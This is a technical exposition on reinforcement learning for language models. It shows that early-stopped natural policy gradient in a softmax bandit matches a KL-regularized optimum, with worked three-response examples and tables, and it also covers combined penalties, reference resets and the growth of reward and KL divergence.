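# Stopping natural policy gradient early as a form of KL regularization

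## Reward, KL penalties and natural policy gradient

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in training a language model. The model writes responses, a scoring rule gives each response a number called its reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with high reward become more probable. Developers rarely want this adjustment to go as far as it can, and they have two simple ways to limit it. One is to penalize the distance between the model and its starting point. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and set the weight of the penalty with a number called the KL coefficient. The other is to stop early, since a few small steps cannot move the model far.

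Does a short run without a KL penalty produce the same model as a long run with one, if we choose the number of steps to match the penalty coefficient?

Some evidence suggests that stopping training early has a similar effect to a KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that, in practice, explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping a run at a chosen KL divergence. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, include a KL penalty in their analysis even though many real runs omit it. They justify this by arguing that training starts from the base model and seldom runs to convergence, so the model typically stays close to the base model anyway. However, two models at the same KL divergence from the starting model can still differ widely in which responses they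 make more probable. In one idealized case, early stopping and a KL penalty are exactly equivalent, because a method called natural policy gradient passes only through solutions of the penalized problem, but real training departs from this case in several ways.

### Human feedback and reward models

Much of the work on KL penalties in language models concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides basic RLHF into three steps: training a model that can follow instructions, collecting human preferences and training a reward model on them, and optimizing the language model against the reward model.

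A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. It is trained on people's comparisons of responses, so that differences between rewards predict which response a person will prefer. Under the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A reward gap of 1 means a predicted 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-reward response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the reward model was trained on every pair in the ranking.

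A reward model outputs a proxy reward, which training maximizes. The gold reward represents what people really want, and it can fall while the proxy reward is still rising. Newer training often drops the reward model and uses tasks where success can be verified, such as math problems with known answers. Lambert lists this as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The theory below applies in both cases, because it needs only a function that assigns a number to each response.

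### A bandit with three responses

A bandit is a reinforcement learning problem in which an agent chooses a single action from several and receives a reward for it. Here there is one prompt, the actions are a finite set of possible responses $y$, and each response has a fixed reward $r(y)$.

The single-prompt bandit is a fairly close simplification of RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* uses the term "bandit environment" for a set-up that presents a prompt, receives a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, also note that recent language-model training assigns the reward once, at the end. With many prompts the problem becomes a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function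 in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) uses this form. The single-prompt version ignores that a language model generates a response token by token and uses the same parameters for all prompts.

A policy $\pi$ gives each response a probability. A softmax policy computes these probabilities from a list of unrestricted numbers $\theta_y$, one per response, called logits:

$$\pi_\theta(y)=\frac{e^{\theta_y}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\theta_{y'}}}.$$

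Only differences between logits matter, since a constant added to all of them cancels in the fraction. The reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the model before reinforcement learning, and the KL penalty measures the trained policy's distance from it.

The running example has three responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the best response is also the least likely. The expected reward before training is $0.3\cdot 1+0.1\cdot 2=0.5$.

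### The KL-regularized objective and its optimum

The KL divergence of a policy from the reference policy is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

The logarithm inside the sum is the log-ratio of the response $y$, so the KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if $\pi$ gives any probability to a response that the reference policy never produces. The order of the two policies matters because the average is over responses from $\pi$, not from the reference policy.

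The KL-regularized objective is expected reward minus the KL coefficient $\beta$ times this divergence:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the recipe to language models, added the penalty to keep the policy from moving too far from the original model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and because an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that plain reward maximization puts all probability on the single best response, which is C in the example, even if the reward captures human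 preferences perfectly.

With the penalty in place, a short calculation yields the exact optimum. Write $r(y)$ as $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and collect the logarithms:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not sum to 1. Let $Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ be their sum, and define

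$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting $Z\pi^*(y)$ for the denominator gives

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it equals zero only at $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$, the KL-regularized optimum, is the unique best policy, and its score is $\beta\log Z$. Rafailov and colleagues carry out the same steps for many prompts, with a separate $Z$ for each. The argument assumes that $\pi$ may be any distribution over responses. A softmax with one logit per response can reach $\pi^*$ if the reference policy gives every response some probability, but a neural network of limited size may not be able to.

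At $\beta=1$ the example works out as follows.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Weight before dividing by $Z$ | Optimum at $\beta=1$ | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.279 | −0.768 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.379 | 0.232 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.343 | 1.232 |

The weights sum to $Z\approx 2.154$. Expected reward has risen from 0.5 to about 1.064 at a KL divergence of about 0.297, so the objective is 0.768, which equals $\log Z$, as expected. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so it scores 0.5. Always answering C maximizes reward at 2 but has a KL divergence of $\log 10\approx 2.303$, so at this coefficient it scores −0.303, which is worse than not training at all.

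For any two responses, the optimal policy multiplies their reference odds by $e$ raised to the reward difference over $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, the odds of C against A start at 1 to 6, and a reward gap of 2 multiplies them by $e^2\approx 7.39$, which brings them to about 1.23 to 1. Two responses with equal reward keep their reference odds, and Nicolicioiu and colleagues use this to argue that the optimum does not in itself sharpen the preference among equally correct answers. In the last column of the table, each extra unit of reward adds $1/\beta=1$ to the log-ratio.

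Adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimum unchanged because $Z$ absorbs it, but multiplying every reward by ten changes the optimum unless $\beta$ is also multiplied by ten. A reported coefficient of 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes a reward model normalized to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's responses, which fixes that scale. The InstructGPT normalization only shifted the rewards, which does not affect the meaning of $\beta$.

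It often helps to replace $1/\beta$ by a single number $\lambda$, the tilt strength, and to consider all policies of the form

$$\pi_\lambda(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)},\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

These policies form the tilting path, which starts at the reference policy when $\lambda=0$ and approaches the best response as $\lambda\to\infty$. Each policy on the path with $\lambda>0$ is the KL-regularized optimum for $\beta=1/\lambda$. This $\beta$ is the policy's effective KL coefficient, whether or not it was trained with a KL penalty.

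### Ordinary and natural policy gradient

Without the KL penalty, the training objective is the expected reward $J(\theta)=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)$. Ordinary policy gradient performs gradient ascent on $J$, adding $\eta\nabla J(\theta)$ to the parameters $\theta$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the step size. The training time is the sum of the step sizes so far, which is $\eta t$ after $t$ equal steps.

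For a softmax policy, raising one logit raises that response's probability and lowers all the others in proportion. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi_\theta(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-J(\theta)\bigr),$$

which is the bandit case of a formula that Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, state for problems with many states. The bracket is the response's advantage, its reward relative to the current average. In the example the advantages at the start are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the gradient is (−0.3, 0.15, 0.15). B and C get the same push. C has three times the advantage of B but only a third of the probability, and the two factors cancel.

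This gradient treats a change of 0.1 in any logit as equally large, although the effects on the policy may differ a good deal. The Fisher information matrix corrects for that. Its definition is

$$F(\theta)=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)^{\top},$$

and for a small parameter change $\delta$ it gives the resulting KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\theta+\delta})\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\delta$. For softmax logits the diagonal entries are $\pi(y)(1-\pi(y))$ and the others are $-\pi(y)\pi(y')$. At the reference policy of the example,

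$$F=\begin{pmatrix}0.24&-0.18&-0.06\\-0.18&0.21&-0.03\\-0.06&-0.03&0.09\end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising the logit of A by 0.1 produces a KL divergence of about 0.0012. The same change to C's logit produces about 0.00045, so changing a rare response's logit produces less KL divergence.

Natural policy gradient asks for the direction that gains the most reward per unit of KL divergence. To find it, maximize $\nabla J^{\top}\delta$ while holding $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}F\delta$ at a small fixed value. The solution satisfies $F\delta\propto\nabla J$, and the update is

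$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,F(\theta)^{\dagger}\,\nabla J(\theta).$$

The dagger denotes the pseudoinverse, which stands in for the inverse when a matrix has none. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the policy nor the KL divergence, so each row of $F$ sums to zero and $F$ has no inverse. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) proves the steepest-ascent property for general families of distributions.

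*A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2002) introduced the method to reinforcement learning, motivated by the inconsistent units of the ordinary gradient update. If a parameter is a length in metres, the gradient of the reward with respect to it has units of one over metres, yet the ordinary update adds this gradient to the parameter. Suppose we replace a single parameter $\theta$ by $\vartheta=\theta/10$. The gradient in $\vartheta$ is ten times as large, and each unit of $\vartheta$ is worth ten units of $\theta$, so one ordinary step moves $\theta$ a hundred times as far as before. The Fisher information also grows by a factor of 100, and the natural step divides the gradient by it, so the natural step moves $\theta$ exactly as far as it did in the old units.

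The same cancellation works in many dimensions. If $M$ is the matrix of derivatives of the old parameters with respect to the new ones, the gradient becomes $M^{\top}\nabla J$ and the Fisher matrix becomes $M^{\top}FM$. When $M$ and $F$ are invertible, the new natural gradient is $M^{-1}F^{-1}\nabla J$, and multiplying it by $M$ gives the original natural gradient, $F^{-1}\nabla J$. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) gives this derivation, and *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022) extends the invariance to models with redundant parameters, such as softmax logits, where the pseudoinverse is needed.

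On a small control problem, Kakade rescaled the parameters by a factor of 10 and found that the natural gradient reached a given level of performance about a thousand times sooner than the ordinary gradient. Its learning curves still differed somewhat between scalings. Kakade attributed this to averaging the Fisher matrix over states, but a more likely cause is the small multiple of the identity matrix added to keep $F$ invertible. That term does not transform with the parameters, while the averaged Fisher matrix does, because its weights depend only on the policy. A bandit with one prompt and exact gradients involves neither the averaging nor the added term.

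The invariance is exact only in the limit of very small steps. *Depth Without the Magic* (2021) states that in this limit, natural gradient follows the same path through the space of models under any smooth, locally invertible parametrization. For finite steps, the invariance holds to first order, according to *A Coordinate-Free Construction of Scalable Natural Gradient* (2018), so the choice of parameters still has some effect. With softmax logits, however, even a large step stays on the tilting path.

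## Why each natural gradient step lands on a KL-regularized optimum

In the softmax bandit, each natural policy gradient step adds $\eta\,r(y)$ to the logit of every response $y$, apart from a constant that does not affect the policy. If training starts at the reference policy, $t$ steps of size $\eta$ produce exactly the KL-regularized optimum for $\beta=1/(\eta t)$. This exact equivalence in the bandit is the strongest argument for treating training time as a regularization strength.

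### The proof

The natural step needs a vector $\delta$ that satisfies $F\delta=\nabla J$. The reward vector $r$ is one. With the entries of the Fisher matrix given earlier, the row of $Fr$ that belongs to response $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,r(y)-\pi(y)\sum_{y'}\pi(y')\,r(y')=\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-J\bigr),$$

which is the gradient of $J$ with respect to $\theta_y$.

If every response has nonzero probability, the other solutions differ from $r$ only by a constant added to every entry. The pseudoinverse gives the shortest solution, which is $r$ minus its unweighted average $\bar r$. In the running example, the rewards 0, 1 and 2 average 1, so the natural gradient is $(-1,0,1)$. Multiplying this by the Fisher matrix at the reference policy gives the ordinary gradient found before, $(-0.3,0.15,0.15)$.

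Since the softmax ignores constants, subtracting $\bar r$ makes no difference to the policy. One step gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)},$$

and repeating it from $\pi_0=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives

$$\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\eta t\,r(y)}.$$

This is the formula for the KL-regularized optimum with $1/\beta$ replaced by $\eta t$. The tilt strength is the training time $\eta t$, so the effective KL coefficient is $1/(\eta t)$.

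With $\eta=0.1$, the example runs as follows.

| Steps | Tilt strength | Effective KL coefficient | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.569 | 0.315 | 0.116 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.439 | 0.362 | 0.199 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.268 | 0.660 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.980 |

The row for ten steps gives the optimum at $\beta=1$ that we calculated by hand earlier. B first gains probability and then loses it, because its reward of 1 is above the average at the start and below it later.

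The steps can differ in size. If their sizes are $\eta_0,\dots,\eta_{t-1}$, the exponents add up and the tilt strength is $\sum_s\eta_s$, so one step of size 1 gives the same policy as ten steps of size 0.1. If reaching the target coefficient takes a fraction of a step, the last step can be shorter. Missing by a whole step also makes little difference here, since stopping after nine steps instead of ten lowers the objective at $\beta=1$ by only about 0.003 from its best value of 0.768.

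This result depends on starting at the reference policy, though. A run that starts at another policy $\pi_0$ produces $\pi_0\,e^{\eta t r}$, normalized, which is the optimum for a KL penalty measured from $\pi_0$. For example, a run that starts from equal probabilities gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 at training time 1. The log-ratio of this policy to the reference policy rises by 1.69 from A to B and by 2.10 from B to C, although the reward rises by 1 both times. These two increases would be equal at an optimum for a KL penalty measured from the reference policy, so no coefficient on that penalty gives this policy.

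### Why the match is exact

Expected reward, $\sum_y\pi(y)r(y)$, is linear in the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ is $r(y)$ whatever the current policy is. Every natural gradient step therefore adds the same vector to the logits.

To see how much depends on this, replace expected reward by a general objective whose derivatives with respect to the probabilities are $g(\pi)$. The same calculation shows that a natural step now adds $\eta\,g(\pi_t)$ to the logits. Up to a constant, after $t$ steps the log-ratio is

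$$\eta\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}g(\pi_s),$$

whereas an interior optimum $\pi^*$ of the penalized problem has log-ratio $g(\pi^*)/\beta$. Early stopping adds up the gradients met along the way, and the penalized problem uses only the gradient at the end. These agree for expected reward because $g$ is always $r$. For a curved objective they usually differ.

A reward that changes during the run similarly breaks the match. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) mentions retraining the reward model on new data from the current policy as one way to keep it accurate. If developers do this after five of ten equal steps, the bandit ends at the optimum for the average of the old and new rewards, not for the new reward.

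Another way to derive the update is to solve a small KL-regularized problem at every step:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\Bigl\{\sum_y\pi(y)r(y)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Bigr\}.$$

This objective has the same form as the original, with the current policy as the reference and $1/\eta$ as the coefficient, so its solution is $\pi_t\,e^{\eta r}$, normalized. The general method is called mirror descent, which follows the current gradient but penalizes the distance moved, using a chosen measure of distance. Lee and Ryu note that natural policy gradient can be viewed as a special case. With KL divergence as the distance, mirror descent is also called exponentiated gradient or multiplicative weights. In the example, each step of size 0.1 multiplies B's weight by 1.105 and C's by 1.221, leaves A's unchanged, and then rescales the three weights to sum to 1.

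Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove the bandit result in a statistical setting in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*. They consider a "randomized predictor", which draws one model at random from a finite collection and uses it to make a prediction. The task is to choose the probability of drawing each model. Average error is linear in those probabilities, so this is the bandit problem with models as the responses and negative error as the reward. They prove that $T$ steps of exponentiated gradient, with no penalty, give the KL-regularized solution with coefficient $1/(\eta T)$. They also note that the step size can be arbitrarily large, since a linear loss has no curvature to limit it.

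### The central path of a linear program

A linear program maximizes a linear function over a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces. The bandit is a simple case whose polytope is the triangle of possible probabilities for its three responses. The central path property, a general result in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024), shows where the KL penalty comes from.

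Take a linear program with objective $c^\top x$ and a smooth convex function $\phi$ with positive curvature in every direction within the polytope. The second derivatives of $\phi$ provide a way to measure the length of small steps. The function also provides a penalty, the Bregman divergence

$$D_\phi(x,x_0)=\phi(x)-\phi(x_0)-\nabla\phi(x_0)^\top(x-x_0),$$

which is the gap between $\phi$ and its tangent at the starting point. Now perform gradient ascent with infinitesimal steps, measuring length by $\phi$. As long as the path stays inside the polytope, its position at time $t$ solves

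$$\max_x\;\Bigl\{c^\top x-\frac1t\,D_\phi(x,x_0)\Bigr\}.$$

The proof tracks $\nabla\phi(x)$ instead of $x$. Along the path, $\nabla\phi(x)$ changes at the constant rate $c$, up to components pointing out of the polytope's plane. By time $t$ it has changed by $tc$, which is the condition for $x$ to maximize the penalized objective.

The choice of $\phi$ determines which penalty training time corresponds to. Negative entropy, $\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, gives the Fisher information as the measure of length and the KL divergence as the penalty. If $\phi$ is half the squared length of $x$, the path is plain gradient ascent in the probabilities themselves and the penalty is half the squared distance from the start. In the example, this path leaves B at 0.3 and moves probability directly from A to C, reaching $(0.4,0.3,0.3)$ at time 0.2. (Ordinary policy gradient, which works on the logits, is different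 again.)

The general property is about infinitesimal steps. Finite steps are exact for softmax logits because the logits equal $\nabla\phi$ up to a constant when $\phi$ is negative entropy, and the path is a straight line in those coordinates. If the parameters were the probabilities, the natural gradient would be $\pi(y)(r(y)-J)$, and a single step of size 1 from the reference policy would land on $(0.30,0.45,0.25)$, which is not on the tilting path.

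Müller and Cayci also show that if several points are optimal, the path converges to the one with the smallest divergence from the start. If B also had a reward of 2, for example, the policy would approach probabilities of 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C, which keeps their reference odds of 3 to 1.

Because the two paths coincide, a theorem about how fast training converges also applies to the reward lost to a KL penalty. In a simple version, expected reward at time $t$ falls short of the maximum by at most $1/t$ times the KL divergence of the best policy from the initial policy. In the example at time 5, this bound is 0.46, while the actual shortfall is 0.020. Müller and Cayci prove that the shortfall shrinks exponentially in $1/\beta$. They also extend the central path property to sequential decisions, using a KL divergence weighted by how often the policy visits each state.

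### Where early stopping only approximates a penalty

Most research on early stopping concerns curved losses, where stopping early corresponds less exactly to explicit regularization. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) studies linear regression, with gradient descent starting from zero coefficients. The explicit alternative to stopping early is ridge regression, which adds $\rho$ times the squared length of the coefficient vector to the squared error.

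Early stopping and ridge regression both recover only part of the unpenalized solution, and they recover less of it in directions where the data vary little. In a direction with variance $s$, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps has recovered a fraction $1-e^{-ts}$ at time $t$, while ridge regression recovers $s/(s+\rho)$. At time 1, in a direction with variance 1, early stopping recovers 63% and ridge with $\rho=1$ recovers 50%. Matching early stopping at that time requires $\rho\approx0.58$ in this direction and $\rho\approx0.95$ in a direction with variance 0.1. No single penalty weight matches it in both directions, because the gradient shrinks as the fit improves, and it shrinks fastest in the high-variance directions.

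The approximation is still good. Ali and colleagues prove that with $\rho=1/t$, the expected squared error of the early-stopped coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. When both methods use their best settings, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22 on average over true coefficients that favour no direction.

They also prove that every early-stopped solution exactly solves some penalized regression problem, but the penalty is a different quadratic function at each time and depends on the data. *On the connections between algorithmic regularization and penalization for convex losses* (Qian and Qian, 2019) gives a geometric condition under which one fixed convex penalty can account for a whole discrete optimization path. The condition requires, among other things, that earlier points with a higher loss lie on the uphill side of the loss at every later point. Knowing that early stopping corresponds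 to some penalty is therefore not very informative by itself. The bandit theorem is more informative because it identifies the penalty as KL divergence from the reference policy and gives its coefficient.

How close the two paths are depends on the curvature of the loss. Suggala, Prasad and Ravikumar (2018), in *Connecting Optimization and Regularization Paths*, bound the distance between them for losses with curvature in every direction. The bound is zero when the curvature is the same in all directions. They also show that the paths can end in different places when the loss is merely convex, using the example $(x+1)^2/(y+100)$, which is minimized everywhere on the line $x=-1$. As the penalty vanishes, the penalized solution approaches the point on that line nearest the starting point, which has the initial $y$. Gradient descent ends at a larger $y$, because raising $y$ also lowers the loss.

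For linear classifiers with convex, strictly decreasing losses, *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) proves a weaker agreement between the gradient descent path and the regularization path, in direction only. When the loss has no minimum, the coefficients can grow without bound, but if either path converges to a direction, the other converges to the same one.

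Paik and colleagues offer the most general comparison. For mirror descent on a smooth convex loss $f$, with constant steps that are not too large, they prove that

$$f(\theta_T)-f(z)\le\frac{1}{\eta T}\Bigl(D_\phi(z,\theta_0)-D_\phi(z,\theta_T)\Bigr)$$

for every comparison point $z$. A solution with an explicit penalty satisfies a similar inequality in which the penalty weight takes the place of $1/(\eta T)$. For ordinary gradient descent the authors turn this into a sandwich. Let $\rho_T=1/(\eta T)$. The loss at $\theta_T$ plus $\rho_T/4$ times the squared distance from the start lies between the best achievable values of two penalized problems, one with weight $\rho_T/4$ and the other with weight $\rho_T$. The time therefore fixes the penalty weight to within a factor of four.

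For exponentiated gradient, the corresponding result uses squared distance, and the factor grows to $2(d+1)$, where $d$ is the number of options. That is about two million for a million possible responses, and a language model has far more. Paik and colleagues derive another version that grows only with $\log d$, and their experiments show much closer agreement than the worst case. Even so, general results about convex losses would give a language-model developer little reason to equate time with a KL coefficient, because the equivalence depends almost entirely on expected reward being linear.

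For predictions on new data, they prove error bounds for early-stopped gradient descent that match those for ridge up to a factor of two in linear, logistic and Poisson regression. The bound for early stopping is smaller, but this does not mean that early stopping is better, because the bounds still differ by a factor of two in the randomized-predictor problem, where both methods produce the same distribution.

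Early stopping can also control error without matching any penalized solution. In *The Statistical Complexity of Early Stopped Mirror Descent*, Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini (2020) prove error bounds for squared loss by showing that, until a suitable stopping time, the divergence from any chosen comparison point to the current solution never exceeds its initial value.

### Using a penalty and early stopping together

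Many runs have a KL penalty and also stop before they converge. In the bandit, the two combine into one formula.

Let $\ell_t(y)$ be the log-ratio of response $y$ after $t$ steps. The penalty changes the natural step from $\eta\,r(y)$ to $\eta\,(r(y)-\beta\,\ell_t(y))$, again up to a constant. On the tilting path the log-ratio is itself $\lambda_t r(y)$ plus a constant, so the step still adds a multiple of the reward and the policy stays on the path. Only the size of the increase changes:

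$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(1-\beta\lambda_t).$$

Starting from $\lambda_0=0$, the solution is

$$\lambda_t=\frac{1-(1-\eta\beta)^t}{\beta}.$$

The first step is the same with or without the penalty, because the log-ratio is zero at the reference policy. With the penalty, later steps shrink as the tilt strength approaches its limit of $1/\beta$, which is 2 when $\beta=0.5$.

| Steps | Tilt without a penalty | Tilt with $\beta=0.5$ | Effective KL coefficient with $\beta=0.5$ |
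|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 2.21 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 1.85 | 0.54 |

The unpenalized run reaches tilt 1 in ten steps, and the penalized run reaches it about halfway through its fourteenth step. Stopping both runs at tilt 1 gives the same policy. A developer who sets $\beta$ to 0.5 and stops after ten steps has a model with an effective KL coefficient of 1.25, because the coefficient would be 0.5 only if the run continued to convergence.

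In *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) analyse the case where the reference policy gives every response equal probability, so the KL penalty becomes an entropy bonus. They find the same factor $1-\eta\beta$ in the policy's convergence rate. If $\eta=1/\beta$, the factor is zero and one step reaches the optimum. With a larger step, the tilt strength overshoots $1/\beta$ and then alternates between values above and below it, diverging if $\eta>2/\beta$.

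With unequal steps, the power $(1-\eta\beta)^t$ becomes the product of the factors $1-\eta_s\beta$, so the sum of the step sizes no longer determines the tilt strength exactly. For very small steps and total training time $T$, the formula approaches $(1-e^{-\beta T})/\beta$, which gives 0.79 instead of 0.80 for the ten-step run.

Stopping early can replace a KL penalty only if the run starts at the reference policy. If it starts elsewhere, each penalized update multiplies the starting point's influence on the log-probabilities by $1-\eta\beta$. In the example, 60% of that influence remains after ten steps and 8% after fifty. Without a penalty, all of it remains, however long the run.

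### Reference resets

Some developers periodically replace the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy during training. Ackermann and colleagues study these reference resets in language models. The effect of the resets is easy to work out in the bandit.

Suppose each round of training solves the penalized problem exactly at coefficient $\beta$ and the next round uses the result as its reference. The first round multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them. The second does the same to the new probabilities, and after $k$ rounds

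$$\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

Running $k$ rounds of KL-regularized optimization at coefficient $\beta$, resetting the reference to the current policy after each round, gives the optimum for a single round at coefficient $\beta/k$. For example, four rounds at 0.5 are equivalent to one round at 0.125. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes the same accumulation of tilt in image-generating models when training repeatedly updates the reference. Each round is also exactly one mirror descent step of size $1/\beta$, so natural policy gradient is a series of reference resets.

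A round that ends after $n$ steps, before it converges, contributes a tilt of $(1-(1-\eta\beta)^n)/\beta$, and the contributions of the rounds still add up. With $\eta=0.1$, $\beta=0.5$ and a reset every ten steps, fifty steps reach a tilt of 4.01, which exceeds the ceiling of 2 that applies without resets. The same fifty steps reach 1.85 without resets and 5 without any penalty. A reset after every step cancels the penalty, because the log-ratio to the current reference is then zero whenever the algorithm computes a gradient. With resets, the coefficient therefore doesn't limit how far the model can move from its original reference.

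Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets lead training to flatter regions, where small parameter changes affect the reward less and the reward model is more accurate. In the exact bandit, resets can only move the policy further along the tilting path, and a longer run or a smaller coefficient would do the same. If resets improve a language model in some other way, the cause must be something the bandit leaves out, such as shared parameters or sampled gradients.

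## Reward, KL and the best stopping point along the path

On the tilting path, training time determines the policy, and therefore its expected reward and its KL divergence from the reference policy, which both follow simple growth laws. When the reward is a flawed proxy, choosing when to stop is equivalent to choosing a KL coefficient, and the proxy reward alone is not enough to make that choice.

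### How fast reward and KL grow

The log-probability of a response on the path is $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+\lambda r(y)-\log Z(\lambda)$. The derivative of $\log Z(\lambda)$ is the current expected reward, $\mu(\lambda)$. As $\lambda$ increases, the probability of $y$ therefore changes at the rate $\pi_\lambda(y)\,(r(y)-\mu(\lambda))$. Multiplying by any function $f(y)$ of the response and summing gives

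$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[f]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(f,r).$$

If $f$ is the reward itself, the covariance is the variance of the reward, so expected reward rises at a rate equal to the reward variance under the current policy. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio, $\lambda\mu(\lambda)-\log Z(\lambda)$, and its derivative is

$$\mu(\lambda)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(r)-\mu(\lambda)=\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(r).$$

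*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the reward formula for any bounded reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) derives the KL formula for a general class of distributions that includes those along the path.

At the start $\lambda$ is zero, so KL is not yet growing, while reward already rises at a rate equal to the variance. Let $V$ be the reward variance under the reference policy. For a short run,

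$$\text{reward gain}\approx V\lambda,\qquad \mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12V\lambda^2,\qquad \text{reward gain}\approx\sqrt{2V\cdot\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Doubling the number of steps in a short run roughly doubles the reward gain and quadruples the KL divergence. In the three-response example, with $V=0.45$ and $\eta=0.1$, going from one step to two raises the gain from 0.046 to 0.096 and the KL divergence from 0.0023 to 0.0098.

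| Tilt strength | Reward variance | Reward gain | KL | Gain predicted by the square-root law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.480 | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 | 0.580 | 0.260 | 0.068 | 0.247 |
| 1 | 0.617 | 0.564 | 0.297 | 0.517 |
| 2 | 0.387 | 1.087 | 1.061 | 0.977 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 1.480 | 2.181 | 1.401 |

At tilt 1 the short-run formulas predict a gain of 0.45 and a KL divergence of 0.225, both too low because the variance rises as C becomes more common. Later the variance shrinks and both curves flatten, so the quadratic law's predictions become far too high. At tilt 5 it predicts a KL divergence of 5.6, but the divergence cannot exceed $\log 10\approx2.30$, its value when the policy always answers C. The square-root law remains fairly accurate in this example, but this is partly luck, because its predictions have no upper limit and the gain cannot exceed 1.5.

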